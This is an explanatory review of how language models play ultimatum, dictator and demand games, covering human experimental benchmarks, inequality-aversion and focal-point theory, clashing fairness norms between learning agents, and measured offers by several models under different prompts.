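# Prompting language models to be fair or selfish in ultimatum, dictator and other division games

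## The games, the human results and the prompts

Division games are short experiments in which players split a sum of money under fixed rules. Economists have run them with people since the early 1980s to learn how much players care about others' payoffs. More recently, researchers have had large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, play the same games. In many of these studies, they first tell the model to be selfish, fair or generous, or to answer as a particular person would, and then observe how it plays.

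One practical reason to study how language models bargain is that companies have begun to let them make decisions on someone else's behalf. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) give this as their reason in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*. An agent loses its owner money if it gives away too much, and it may get no deal if it asks for too much.

### Three ways to divide 100 dollars

Suppose Ann and Ben have 100 dollars to divide. In the dictator game, Ann decides how much Ben gets, and Ben cannot refuse. If Ann cares only about her own money, she keeps all 100 dollars.

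Some versions let Ben reject Ann's offer but are still dictator games, because his refusal cannot hurt her. *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on one in which Ann keeps the whole pot if Ben refuses.

In the ultimatum game, Ann proposes a division, and if Ben rejects it, both get nothing. If both players are purely self-interested, Ben accepts one dollar because he prefers it to nothing. Ann foresees this and offers one dollar, or even nothing if she expects Ben to accept when he gets nothing either way. Game theorists call this a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is the best one available at every point the game could reach. This condition rules out empty threats. Ben might announce beforehand that he will refuse anything under 40 dollars, but Ann knows that he will take 10 dollars if she offers it.

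In the demand game, Ann and Ben each name a share at the same time. If the shares add up to 100 dollars or less, each gets what he or she named; otherwise both get nothing. A self-interested player's best demand depends on what the other is expected to ask for. If Ann expects Ben to ask for 40, her best demand is 60, and if she expects him to ask for 90, it is 10. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing a demand alone. It is also an equilibrium for both to demand the full 100, since neither can then get more than zero by changing alone. Two players can therefore end in disagreement, where they fail to settle on a division and both lose by it, even if each would have been content with many different divisions. Fifty-fifty is an obvious focal point (a solution that stands out to both, so that each expects the other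 to choose it), but nothing in the payoffs singles it out.

Cook and colleagues also use a variant called the pie game as a check on the other games. Ann divides the money into two piles and Ben picks the one he wants. Even a selfish Ann divides equally, because Ben would take the larger pile. An even split is therefore not evidence of fairness, but it does suggest that the player understood the rules.

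### How people play

People do not play like the self-interested Ann and Ben. The usual benchmark for the dictator game is *Dictator games* (Engel, 2011), a meta-analysis of many experiments. Dictators gave away about 28% on average, a figure that Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), for example, use in *Benevolent Dictators?* as a comparison for their language models. But giving varied widely, with 36% of dictators giving nothing, 17% giving exactly half and 5% giving everything. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed the data in 2014 and confirmed most of the results, but they found that dictators give less if they can also take money from the other player, an effect that Engel had reported as insignificant.

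Offers are higher in the ultimatum game. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% on average and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Average offers in single experiments ranged from 26% in a study in Peru to 51% in one in Japan. The most common offer is an equal split, as it was in the first ultimatum experiment, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published in 1982. According to Falk's *Experimental and behavioral economics*, 7 of the 21 proposers in that experiment offered half, and the mean offer was 37%. A week later, with experienced players, 2 of 21 offered half, the mean fell to 32%, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

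Very low offers are rare even when a lot of money is at stake. Across the experiments tabulated in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (Fehr and Schmidt, 1999), 71% of offers were between 40% and 50% of the pot, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. In one of those experiments, in Indonesia, the pot was worth three months of the participants' income, and 57% of offers were still between 40% and 50%.

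The 40% can reflect fear of rejection as well as generosity. If Ann offers Ben 40 dollars in the ultimatum game, she may be kind, or she may be greedy and worried that he will say no. If she gives him 28 dollars as a dictator, she has nothing to fear from him, so the gift must reflect some concern for Ben, for a rule she believes in, or perhaps for how she looks to the experimenter.

Forsythe and colleagues separated fairness from fear of rejection in 1994 by comparing the two games directly. If fairness alone drove ultimatum offers, removing the veto should make no difference, but people offered more when the other side could refuse. Cochard, Le Gallo and colleagues repeated the comparison on a much larger scale in *Social preferences across different populations* (2021), using 96 ultimatum results and 144 dictator results selected by similar criteria. The average offer was 41.5% in the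 ultimatum game and 25.3% in the dictator game. They call the extra amount that a proposer adds to avoid rejection a "strategic gift", which is about 16 dollars out of 100 on these averages.

The gap between the games varies with economic development. Cochard and colleagues estimate that it is about 18 percentage points in the most economically developed countries and only 6 in the least developed, mainly because dictators in poorer countries give more. A single "human" benchmark hides such differences. The comparison with language models has another weakness. Both Oosterbeek and colleagues and Cochard and colleagues left out experiments without real money, whereas language models only write about dividing imaginary dollars.

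### The Fehr–Schmidt model of inequality aversion

Fehr and Schmidt proposed a simple formula to account for the human results. They keep the assumption that people choose rationally, but suppose that some people are inequality averse: they count unequal payoffs as a cost, whichever side gains from them. If a player receives x and the other player receives y, the first player's utility is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

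"max" picks the larger of the two numbers in the brackets, so only one penalty can apply at a time. α (alpha) measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β (beta) measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Both are zero for a purely selfish player.

Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. They also assume that it is no larger than α, because people seem to mind being worse off more than being better off. At β = 1, a player who was ahead would be willing to throw away a dollar just to reduce the lead, which they find very implausible. They set no upper limit on α. Someone with α = 4 would give up one dollar to reduce a richer opponent's payoff by 1.25 dollars, and some people in bargaining experiments do seem to behave this way.

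Now take the responder in the ultimatum game. Call the whole pot 1 and Ben's share s, with s below one half. If he accepts, he gets s, Ann gets 1 − s, and he is behind by 1 − 2s. His utility is s − α(1 − 2s). If he rejects, both get nothing and his utility is 0. He therefore accepts only if

s ≥ α(1 − 2s), which rearranges to s ≥ α / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0.5 the threshold is 0.5/2, or 25%. An offer of 25 dollars leaves Ben 50 dollars behind the proposer, and half of 50 cancels the 25 he gains. At 20 dollars he is 60 behind and his utility is 20 − 30 = −10, so he prefers to reject the offer, which leaves both players with nothing.

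A researcher can also use this inequality to infer preferences from an observed rejection. If Ben turns down 20%, then 0.2 must be less than α / (1 + 2α), so α must exceed 1/3. The threshold stays below one half however large α becomes. Ben always accepts offers of half or more because, with β below 1, any dislike of being ahead is smaller than the benefit of the money he receives.

The dictator's choice depends on β. Suppose that Ann is ahead and gives away one more dollar. She loses a dollar, but the gap closes by two, which is worth 2β to her. If β is greater than 1/2, giving makes her better off until the split is equal. She stops there because giving more would both lose her money and put her behind. If β is less than 1/2, she gives nothing, and if it is exactly 1/2, she is indifferent among all divisions from keeping everything to an equal split.

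An ultimatum proposer with β above 1/2 also offers half. One with a lower β offers the least that Ben will accept, which is 25 dollars if his α is 0.5, but she normally does not know his α. To fit the experiments, Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 30% of people have α = 0, 30% have 0.5, 30% have 1 and 10% have 4. The table shows what a completely selfish proposer could expect from this population if responders who are indifferent between accepting and rejecting accept.

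| α of the most demanding responder who accepts | Offer needed | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 30% | $30 |
| 0.5 | $25 | 60% | $45 |
| 1 | $33.33 | 90% | $60 |
| 4 | $44.44 | 100% | $55.56 |

Her best offer is a third of the pot even though she does not care about Ben at all, so an ultimatum offer on its own is a poor measure of generosity. Researchers can learn about α from rejections and about β from dictator gifts, but an ultimatum offer depends on both β and the proposer's guess about the responder's α.

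Inequality aversion rules out the most unequal divisions in the demand game, but it leaves many equilibria. If Ann and Ben both have α = 0.5, neither will accept less than 25 dollars, and every division from 25–75 to 75–25 is an equilibrium, so the players still have to coordinate on one.

The formula predicts that dictators will almost always give either nothing or half, but nearly half of real dictators choose some other amount. Fehr and Schmidt concede that a fair number of people seem to have a nonlinear dislike of being ahead, so the first dollars of a lead bother them less than the last. It would therefore be wrong to treat the 28% average as the choice of a typical person with a typical β.

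The formula also depends only on how much each person ends up with. Ben may reject 20 dollars because he thinks Ann meant to insult him, but might accept the same amount if a coin toss had decided it. Fehr and Schmidt agree that intentions matter, but left them out to keep the mathematics manageable. They treat an equal split as fair because participants enter the laboratory as equals and get their roles at random. If Ann had earned the money, or Ben were much poorer, the two might reasonably disagree about which rule for dividing it is fair.

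Cook and colleagues fit a version of this formula to language models but swap the letters, so their α is the dislike of being ahead.

### What researchers write in the prompt

The prompt, the text a language model receives before it answers, describes the game. Most chat models take a system prompt, which sets the model's role or rules before the task, and a user prompt, which contains the task. Einwiller and colleagues use "You are a helpful assistant." as their default system prompt, and also test the much longer ones that companies wrote for their own chatbots.

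The user prompt then explains the game. One of Araujo and Uhlig's prompts begins "You have $10 to distribute between yourself and another artificial intelligence model", states the rule about refusal, and asks how much the model proposes and why. A model's baseline is its behavior when the prompt assigns no persona and gives no fairness instruction. Even a baseline prompt is not entirely neutral, because someone must still decide whether the model plays for itself or advises a human, and "helpful assistant" is already a kind of role.

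A fairness instruction tells the model directly to be fair or to follow a stated rule of division, such as "Offer the other player half of the money." A model told only to "be fair" has to decide what fairness means in that game.

A persona prompt tells the model to act as a certain kind of person or character, and here the studies differ in a way that matters for reading their results. Some personas name a value: "You are a selfish person." Cook and colleagues wrote contrasting system prompts of this sort, "You are a fair and equitable agent" against "You are a rationally optimizing agent". (The second is not strictly a selfish persona. In Fehr and Schmidt's terms someone with β = 0.6 is optimizing perfectly well when she gives away half.)

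Other personas give mostly facts about a person's life, such as "You are a 54-year-old married secretary from Dallas, Georgia." That line condenses a persona called Kayla, which Cook and colleagues took from a collection of invented profiles that the chip company NVIDIA built to match the population of the United States. The full text also hints at Kayla's character by mentioning her Southern charm and occasional competitive streak.

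A model that keeps all 100 dollars after reading the word "selfish" in its prompt is interpreting the word correctly and following it. Kayla's age, job and home town don't specify how to divide money. If these details change the offer, the most likely reason is that the model has learned an association between people like her and generosity, which may be accurate or a stereotype. An unchanged offer isn't necessarily a failure, since real secretaries and accountants may not divide money very differently either. Researchers would need data on how similar people divide money to tell whether the model's offer is realistic. *A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Social Agents in Game-Theoretic Scenarios* (Feng, Dou and colleagues, 2024) cautions that persona text in a system prompt may not be enough to simulate a particular preference.

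Even a persona that names a value does not settle what the model should do when the other player can refuse. A selfish dictator keeps everything, but a selfish proposer offers one dollar to a responder who cares only about money and about a third of the pot to the responders in the table. Either offer could therefore be faithful to the role. The labels can also have surprising effects on responders, since a selfish Ben accepts any positive offer, while a Ben who hates unfairness turns money down.

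## How a shared idea of fairness can prevent disagreement, and when it cannot

Ann and Ben both lose if they disagree in the demand game, but wanting to avoid this does not help them choose a division. Every exact division is an equilibrium, because a player who asks for a dollar more gets nothing and one who asks for a dollar less gets that much less. If the players can demand any whole number of dollars from 0 to 100, there are 101 such divisions.

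*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) uses a smaller version with a pot of 10 and three possible demands. Each cell shows Ann's payoff, then Ben's.

| | Ben demands 3 | Ben demands 5 | Ben demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann demands 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
| Ann demands 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Ann demands 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The equilibria are 3–7, 5–5 and 7–3. Two players who chose at random would disagree a third of the time and leave part of the pot unclaimed another third. If each expects the other to demand 5, demanding 5 is best even for a player who cares only about money. A fairness norm (a shared rule about which division is acceptable) can therefore help just by changing what the players expect of each other. Inequality aversion instead changes what they want, and it still leaves many equilibria.

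### Focal points

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how people can form such expectations without talking. One of his examples is a couple who lose each other in a department store. The husband gains little by working out where his wife would go if she weren't looking for him, because she is trying to guess where he will go. They need a place so obvious that each expects the other to expect it.

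A focal point has to be unique as well as prominent. Schelling gave people a map with one house and many crossroads and asked them to find each other. The eleven who chose the house all met, while the four who chose a crossroads each picked a different one.

He also asked 41 people to divide 100 dollars into two piles, A and B, and told them that they and a partner would win 100 dollars each if their divisions matched. Of the 41, 36 split the money equally. Fairness can hardly explain this, because matching partners would win the same amount however they split the money. The equal split stood out from the others. It also stands out in the demand game if Ann and Ben are in identical positions, because it is the only split without a mirror image. If 60–40 comes to mind, so does 40–60, and the players would need some reason to prefer one to the other.

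Schelling thought that focal points would also work where players want different outcomes. In his informal trials, players often accepted the obvious solution even when it disadvantaged them, knowing that the other player expected this. *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) describes later experiments that were less encouraging. In 2008, Crawford and colleagues asked pairs of players to try to choose the same option from two labeled X and Y. When both options paid each player 5 dollars, 76% chose X, which gives two random players a 64% chance of matching. The researchers then changed the payoffs so that X paid one player 5.10 dollars and the other 5, while Y did the reverse. The chance of matching fell to 38%, below the 50% that tossing coins would give.

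The equal split avoids this problem in a symmetric demand game because it favors neither side. People may also be drawn to it for other reasons, such as inequality aversion or guilt. Isoni and colleagues warn that in experiments with equal payoffs, these motives are hard to distinguish from the search for a focal point.

### Norms as conventions

Some philosophers and economists treat bargaining norms as conventions, like driving on the right. People adjust their demands to what others have demanded before, and eventually everyone expects the same division. According to *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, a central finding of evolutionary models of the demand game is that the equal demand is more likely to take over than unequal ones.

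A population will not necessarily settle on equal demands. In the game with demands of 3, 5 and 7, three sevenths of a population might demand 3 while the rest demand 7. Those who demand 3 always get it. Those who demand 7 succeed only when they meet someone who demands 3, so they also average 3. A newcomer who demanded 5 would average only about 2.1, because most partners would demand 7. Nobody gains by changing alone, although everyone would get 5 if they all demanded half. About a third of all meetings in this population end in disagreement.

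In *Positive feedback in coordination games*, Hwang and Rey-Bellet (2018) study which convention lasts longest when people sometimes make mistakes. Their simulated players usually choose the best reply to what others are doing but occasionally choose something worse, and they make a mistake less often the more it would lower their payoff. Occasionally, enough mistakes accumulate to push the population into a new convention. In the long run, the players settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement. This solution splits the money equally if a dollar is worth the same to both sides, but can be unequal otherwise.

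The long-run division becomes more equal than the Nash solution when players experiment only with demands that would benefit them if everyone adopted the new convention. In the original version, some shifts away from equality came from mistakes by people who would lose from the shift, and this restriction excludes those mistakes.

Other models predict other norms. Vanderschraaf (2018), in *Learning Bargaining Conventions*, finds that players who learn from experience can settle on many conventions. He concludes that equal shares and equal gains in payoff can both become focal, and that equal gains tend to prevail when the two conflict. *Bargaining and the dynamics of divisional norms* instead finds that the utilitarian solution, which maximizes the total payoff, is especially stable. Models of repeated play can thus explain why a group has a norm, but which norm they predict depends on how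 the modeler assumes people learn and make mistakes.

In *Focal Points and Bargaining*, Binmore and colleagues (1993) had a group of laboratory subjects play the same demand game repeatedly with changing partners. Isoni and colleagues cite this as evidence that an equilibrium can persist once something has led the players to it.

Software agents can also learn to coordinate this way. In *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022) built agents that observe each other's past demands and estimate how the opponent will react. Each agent's reward depends partly on its own earnings and partly on how much of the pot the pair uses. The agents learned to coordinate without exchanging messages. Two agents that meet only once cannot learn from each other's past demands, so they have to rely on norms they already have. Those norms may differ if two companies trained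 the agents separately.

### Two fair rules that clash

*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a game in which two players each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 4 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

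Both concerts are equilibria, and moving from either one to the other makes one player worse off. To choose between them, the players could use a welfare function, a formula that combines both payoffs into one score. A welfare function is impartial if the score stays the same when the players swap payoffs. The table compares three impartial welfare functions: the total payoff, the payoff of the worse-off player, and the product of the payoffs.

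| Outcome | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total | Worse-off player | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | **5** | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | 4 | **2** | 4 |
| One fair coin decides for both | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | **4.5** |
| They choose differently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bach gives the larger total payoff, and Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more. Tossing a fair coin to choose the concert maximizes the product of expected payoffs. If p is the probability of Bach, player 1 expects 2 + 2p and player 2 expects 2 − p, and the product, 4 + 2p − 2p², is highest when p is one half. Both players have to use the same coin toss. If each tossed a separate coin, they would choose different concerts half the time and expect only 1.5 and 0.75.

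Stastny and colleagues use the term "normative disagreement" for a clash between agents trained by separate developers on inconsistent welfare functions. More generally, it can arise between any parties who follow different but defensible rules of fair division, even when neither is selfish. For example, if player 1 chooses Stravinsky to help the worse-off player while player 2 chooses Bach to raise the total, both act against their own interests and both get nothing.

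The clash depends on the payoffs being asymmetric. If they were 3–2 for Bach and 2–3 for Stravinsky, a shared coin flip would give each player 2.5 on average and would be optimal under every impartial welfare function. Impartiality also rules out some unreasonable demands. In a game with possible payoffs of 15–10 and 1–11, player 2 would prefer 1–11, but no impartial welfare function would rank it above 15–10.

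The same thing can happen with money. In an invented example, suppose Ann contributed 70 dollars to a pot and Ben contributed 30. Ann thinks shares should be proportional to contributions, so she demands 70. Ben thinks shares should be equal, so he demands 50. The demands add up to 120, so both get nothing, although either rule would have worked if both had used it. If they swapped beliefs, Ann would demand 50 and Ben 30. Both would be paid, but nobody would get the remaining 20 dollars.

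### How people handle unequal contributions

Mehta and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 1992, which Isoni and colleagues describe. Each player in a pair received four playing cards, and the pair could pool their four aces for 10 pounds. They then played a demand game for the money. When each player held two aces, 95% demanded 5 pounds. When one held three aces and the other held one, only about half demanded 5 pounds.

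| Player's aces | Demanded £5 | Demanded a quarter or three quarters, in line with their aces | Demanded £6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 48% | 33% (£2.50) | not given |
| Three | 52% | 12% (£7.50) | 24% |

If we pair these players at random, at least 17% of pairs disagree because the player with one ace demands 5 pounds and the other demands 6 or 7.50. Another 17% leave 2.50 pounds unclaimed because one player demands 2.50 and the other 5. It is striking that the aces had any effect, since players got them at random and did no work for them.

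Even "equal" can be ambiguous. In 1979 experiments by Roth and Malouf, pairs of players bargained over 100 points. Each point gave a player a 1% chance of winning their own prize, and the two prizes could differ. Pairs often split the points 50–50 when players knew only their own prize, but often equalized expected earnings when they knew both. With prizes of $20 and $5, for example, equal expected earnings would require giving 20 points to the player with the $20 prize and 80 to the other.

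Bargainers who can talk have more chances to find a compromise, but a strong enough commitment to fairness can rule out every deal. Birkeland and Tungodden (2013), in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, prove this for a broad class of preferences. In one of their examples, a player who receives share x of the pot has utility

U = x − w(x − f)²

where f is the share that the player considers fair and w is the weight on fairness. Disagreement is worth zero. A selfish player has w = 0 and will accept any positive share. As w grows, the smallest acceptable share rises toward f. If the two fair shares add up to more than the whole pot and both players care enough about fairness, no division satisfies both. If the fair shares add up to exactly the whole pot, a deal always exists, because both players prefer the fair division to nothing.

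Birkeland and Tungodden imagine two executives dividing a bonus. One produced four times as much as the other, but the other's output was worth three times as much because of market prices. The executive who produced more thinks effort should count and considers 80% a fair share, while the other thinks market value should count and considers 75% fair. With w = 8 for both, they will accept no less than 54% and 50%, which add up to more than the pot. Birkeland and Tungodden argue that 8 is a realistic weight, since two earlier studies, one of which Tungodden co-wrote, estimated average weights of 6.0 and 7.7.

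The same formula gives a different result for Ann and Ben. With w = 8, Ann will accept 46 dollars or more and Ben will accept about 30.50 or more, so many deals are possible. The weight would have to reach about 50 to rule out every deal. They get nothing in the demand game because they have to name their shares at the same time, without finding out what the other would accept. Ann and Ben could reach a deal by talking, but the two executives could not.

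Pham, Jiang and Kamijo (2025), in *When Norms are Abandoned*, tested how firmly people hold to such rules. Their 114 participants first chose one of three rules: equal shares, shares in proportion to contributions, or "equal gain", in which each player gets their contribution back plus half the profit. With contributions of 400 and 100 yen and a pot of 2,000, the larger contributor would get 1,000 yen under equal shares, 1,600 under proportional shares and 1,150 under equal gain. Equal gain was the most popular rule (40%), followed by proportional shares (35%) and equal shares (25%). They then did a task that determined who would contribute more.

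Two people who had chosen the same rule in advance could apply it, but in 48% of these pairs at least one player preferred to bargain once they knew how the rule would affect them. The choice to bargain was usually self-serving. The larger contributor started the bargaining in all 20 cases where the pair had chosen equal shares, and the smaller contributor did so in 42 of the 43 cases where the pair had chosen proportional shares.

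Pairs earned much more when they could communicate. On average, they earned 72% of the pot in a demand game without messages, 89% when they could first exchange messages for a minute, and 95% when they could exchange offers freely. These averages mix pairs with the same rule and pairs with different rules, so they do not measure how much pairs lose by disagreeing about what is fair. Players whose bargaining failed also got their contributions back, so they lost less than they would have in the standard game.

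### Learning agents with the same or different norms

Stastny and colleagues directly measured how much players lose when their norms clash, using small programs that learned by trial and error. Two of their four games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, had one obvious way to cooperate. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player does better by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the Coin Game, a red player and a blue player move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. Any coin earns a player 1 point, but when a player takes a coin of the other's color, the other loses 2 points.

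The remaining two games had several reasonable ways to cooperate. They were a repeated Bach or Stravinsky game with payoffs of 4–1 and 2–2, and a new version of the Coin Game with two kinds of coins. The players could collect a "cooperation coin" only by moving onto it together, while only the player of the matching color could collect a "disagreement coin". Always taking the cooperation coins gave the largest total but benefited one player more. A rule based on both the total and equality would let the disadvantaged player occasionally take a disagreement coin.

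The researchers used two learning methods. In Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which has no explicit welfare function, an agent takes into account how its behavior will change what the other agent learns. The other method, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, trains one policy to maximize a chosen welfare function and another to punish. The agent cooperates until it detects a defection, then punishes for a while. Some of these agents maximized the total payoff, and others maximized the total minus a penalty for inequality.

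The researchers paired trained agents with partners from the same training run and with partners from separate runs. They scored each pair from 0 (complete failure to cooperate) to 1 (the best possible result), using whichever of the two welfare functions gave the higher score, so a pair could do well by following either norm.

Separately trained agents usually cooperated in the games with one obvious way to cooperate. In the bargaining games, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. LOLA agents learned to coordinate on Bach in some runs and Stravinsky in others, and failed to coordinate when the researchers paired agents from runs with different outcomes.

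The LOLA evidence from the new Coin Game is weak because nearly all the agents learned fairly equal outcomes. The researchers labeled the runs closest to the largest total "utilitarian", but these differed little from the other runs, and pairing agents from the two groups caused only a small extra loss. They also discarded runs in which neither agent learned to collect coins. For tit-for-tat in Bach or Stravinsky, they discarded agents that were supposed to maximize the total but had learned the equal outcome.

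The tit-for-tat results for the new Coin Game are clearer. The rows list the welfare functions that the agent in one role could use, and the columns list those that the agent in the other role could use.

| | Total only | Equality-minded only | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality-minded only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two clashing pairs scored 0.12 and 0.92, so the damage depended almost entirely on which agent held which norm. The likely reason is that an equality-minded agent in the disadvantaged role takes disagreement coins as compensation, and its partner punishes this as defection. With the norms reversed, the advantaged agent would allow compensation, but the other agent never takes it. Similarly, Ann and Ben got nothing when they demanded 70 and 50, but only wasted some of the pot when they demanded 50 and 30.

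Stastny and colleagues call the "either" agents norm-adaptive, meaning that they can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each agent starts with one welfare function from its list. If its partner seems to be following a different one, it picks again at random from the list. It punishes only behavior that it classifies as real defection. Making one agent flexible raised the worst pair's score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was flexible. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had nothing in common.

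### Flexible agents are easier to exploit

A flexible agent ends up following its partner's norm if the partner refuses to change. Suppose player 1 in Bach or Stravinsky is flexible and player 2 always insists on Stravinsky. Player 1 will eventually switch, and both will get 2. If both had been flexible, they would have settled on each concert half the time, and player 2 would have expected only 1.5 (ignoring the rounds they lose while searching). Player 2 therefore gains by being stubborn. Similarly, player 1 would get 4 instead of an expected 3 by insisting on Bach against a flexible partner. But if both are stubborn, they get nothing. Deciding how flexible to be is therefore another bargaining problem, with much the same structure as the original one.

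Stastny and colleagues argue that better programming cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose player 1 sticks to the Bach norm while player 2 follows the Stravinsky norm, including any punishments it prescribes. If player 1 could earn more than 2 per round this way, player 1 would gain by breaking the Stravinsky norm, so that norm would not be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, player 2 cannot earn more than 1 per round by breaking the Bach norm. So if both norms are safe from exploitation, the players get at most 2 and 1 when they clash. Compared with agreeing on either concert, this leaves one player worse off and the other no better off. An agent that reliably did better against all kinds of partners would have to give up some protection against exploitation.

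These agents had advantages that real negotiators often lack. They knew each other's payoffs, and the researchers had given the flexible ones a short list of norms to choose from. A language model may not know what the other side values, and it has to work out from its prompt which norms are relevant.

### Predictions for prompts

Researchers can test these ideas on language models by giving the two sides the same or different fairness instructions and counting how often they disagree. Giving both sides a precise norm, such as "demand a share in proportion to your contribution", should reduce disagreement, and should help most when contributions differ, because an equal split is already an obvious choice when contributions are equal. Researchers would also need to check that the models follow the instruction, since many of the people in Pham and colleagues' experiment abandoned a rule they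 had chosen themselves.

Giving a norm to only one side may hurt that side. A model told to demand half will do well against an opponent that demands 50 dollars, but will get nothing against one that demands 60. Without the instruction, it might have asked for 40 and made a deal. A norm that calls for a small share is less likely to cause disagreement, but it may leave money unclaimed or let a greedy opponent take most of the pot. The scores of 0.12 and 0.92 show why experimenters should swap the instructions between the two sides.

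The word "fair" alone may be too vague to prevent disagreement. If Ann and Ben contributed equally, most readings of it lead to the same division. If they contributed 70 and 30, it could mean equal or proportional shares. Suppose two models are dividing 100 dollars for Ann and Ben, and each picks one of these readings at random. A quarter of the time they will demand 70 and 50 and get nothing, and another quarter of the time they will demand 50 and 30 and leave 20 dollars unclaimed. On average they will collect 70 dollars in total, whereas they would collect all 100 if both were given either precise rule. If each model instead picks the reading that favors its own side, they will demand 70 and 50 every time and get nothing.

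## How models divide money when no one tells them to be fair

Researchers need to know how a model divides money without a fairness instruction to see what the instruction changes. Recent experiments show wide variation, with average ultimatum offers ranging from 2% to 68% of the pot depending on the model and the prompt. An earlier review of 15 comparisons of models with people, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026), concluded that models divide money more equally than people do, but it relied largely on abstracts.

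### Average offers in the ultimatum game

Araujo and Uhlig tested six models as proposers with pots of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 dollars. The model played for itself in some prompts and advised a human in others. The responder was either a human or another AI. Araujo and Uhlig asked each version of the question at least 50 times, starting fresh each time. The last three columns of the table show estimated changes in the offer, in percentage points.

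| Model | Average offer | Lowest share it would accept | Change if it advises a human | Change if the responder is human | Change per tenfold rise in the pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | −10.2 | +6.8 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | −1.1 | −23.6 | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 33.1% | 16.5% | −12.8 | +27.2 | −4.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | −71.6 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
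| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | +0.9 | +6.6 | −5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | −5.3 | +12.9 | −15.6 |

GPT-5 mini comes close to the purely self-interested proposer of game theory, while Mistral and the small Llama give away more than half.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) found a similar spread in twelve open-weight models. Seven offered between 47% and 51% on average, three offered 20% to 22%, and one offered 60%. Only Qwen2.5-14B matched the human average of 40%. Neither a model's developer nor its size reliably predicted its offers. For example, Qwen3-8B offered 22%, but both a smaller and a larger model from the same series offered half.

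Consumer chatbots may vary less in their offers. Gu (2026), in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and two versions of Gemini, and all five offered between 30% and 47%. Gu suggests that later training has moved models toward human norms. But the two studies' results may differ because they tested different kinds of model, since five of Araujo and Uhlig's six were open-weight and some of those were very small.

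### Playing for itself or advising a human

Llama 3.3 70B's offers changed the most between playing for itself and advising a user. When it played for itself against another AI with 10 dollars at stake, it offered an estimated 92% of the pot. When a user wrote "I need your help with an economic problem" and described the same game, it recommended offering about 7%. Across all stakes and opponents, the drop was about 72 percentage points. The model's overall average of 44% resembles a typical human offer only because it combines very high offers with very low ones.

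Einwiller and colleagues mention a lack of self-interest as one possible reason why models are generous. A language model has no use for money, whereas a user who asks for help presumably wants to earn some. This difference would explain why GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-R1 and both Llamas offered less when they advised a human, but not why Gemma and Mistral barely changed. In any case, a company that wants a model to bargain for its customers can't learn much from how the model plays for itself.

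Four of the six models offered more to humans than to AIs, which may be sensible because people reject low offers. Gemma offered humans 24 points less than AIs. All five products Gu tested offered more to humans, by 4 to 25 points. Gu thinks that training on human feedback makes models behave as if they were human, but their training data probably includes the results of past ultimatum experiments, which would explain the higher offers just as well.

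When the pot was larger, four of Araujo and Uhlig's models offered a smaller share, GPT-5 mini offered almost the same share, and Gemma offered a larger one, mainly when it advised humans. In the dictator game, Einwiller and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash also became more generous with larger amounts, whereas people become less generous.

### Minimum offers and forgone money

Every model in the table offered more on average than the minimum it would have accepted. The written explanations often mention the risk of rejection. For example, Mistral advised a human to offer an AI 9 of 10 dollars so that the AI would be more likely to accept. Araujo and Uhlig first called offers above half "altruistic" and suspected that training for helpfulness had caused them. In a revised abstract, they instead conclude that these offers reflect the risk of rejection.

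The paper acknowledges that a model's explanation does not prove what caused its offer. The reasoning in the explanation is also poor, because nearly everyone accepts half, so offering 9 dollars instead of 5 costs 4 dollars and hardly reduces the risk of rejection.

To estimate how much money the proposers gave up, Araujo and Uhlig assumed humans reject anything below 25%. For AI responders, they used the average minimum the same model had named in that situation. If Ann has 100 dollars and Ben will accept 25, she can earn at most 75. If she offers 50, she gives up 25 dollars, or a third of what she could have earned. If she offers 24, Ben rejects the offer and she gives up all 75.

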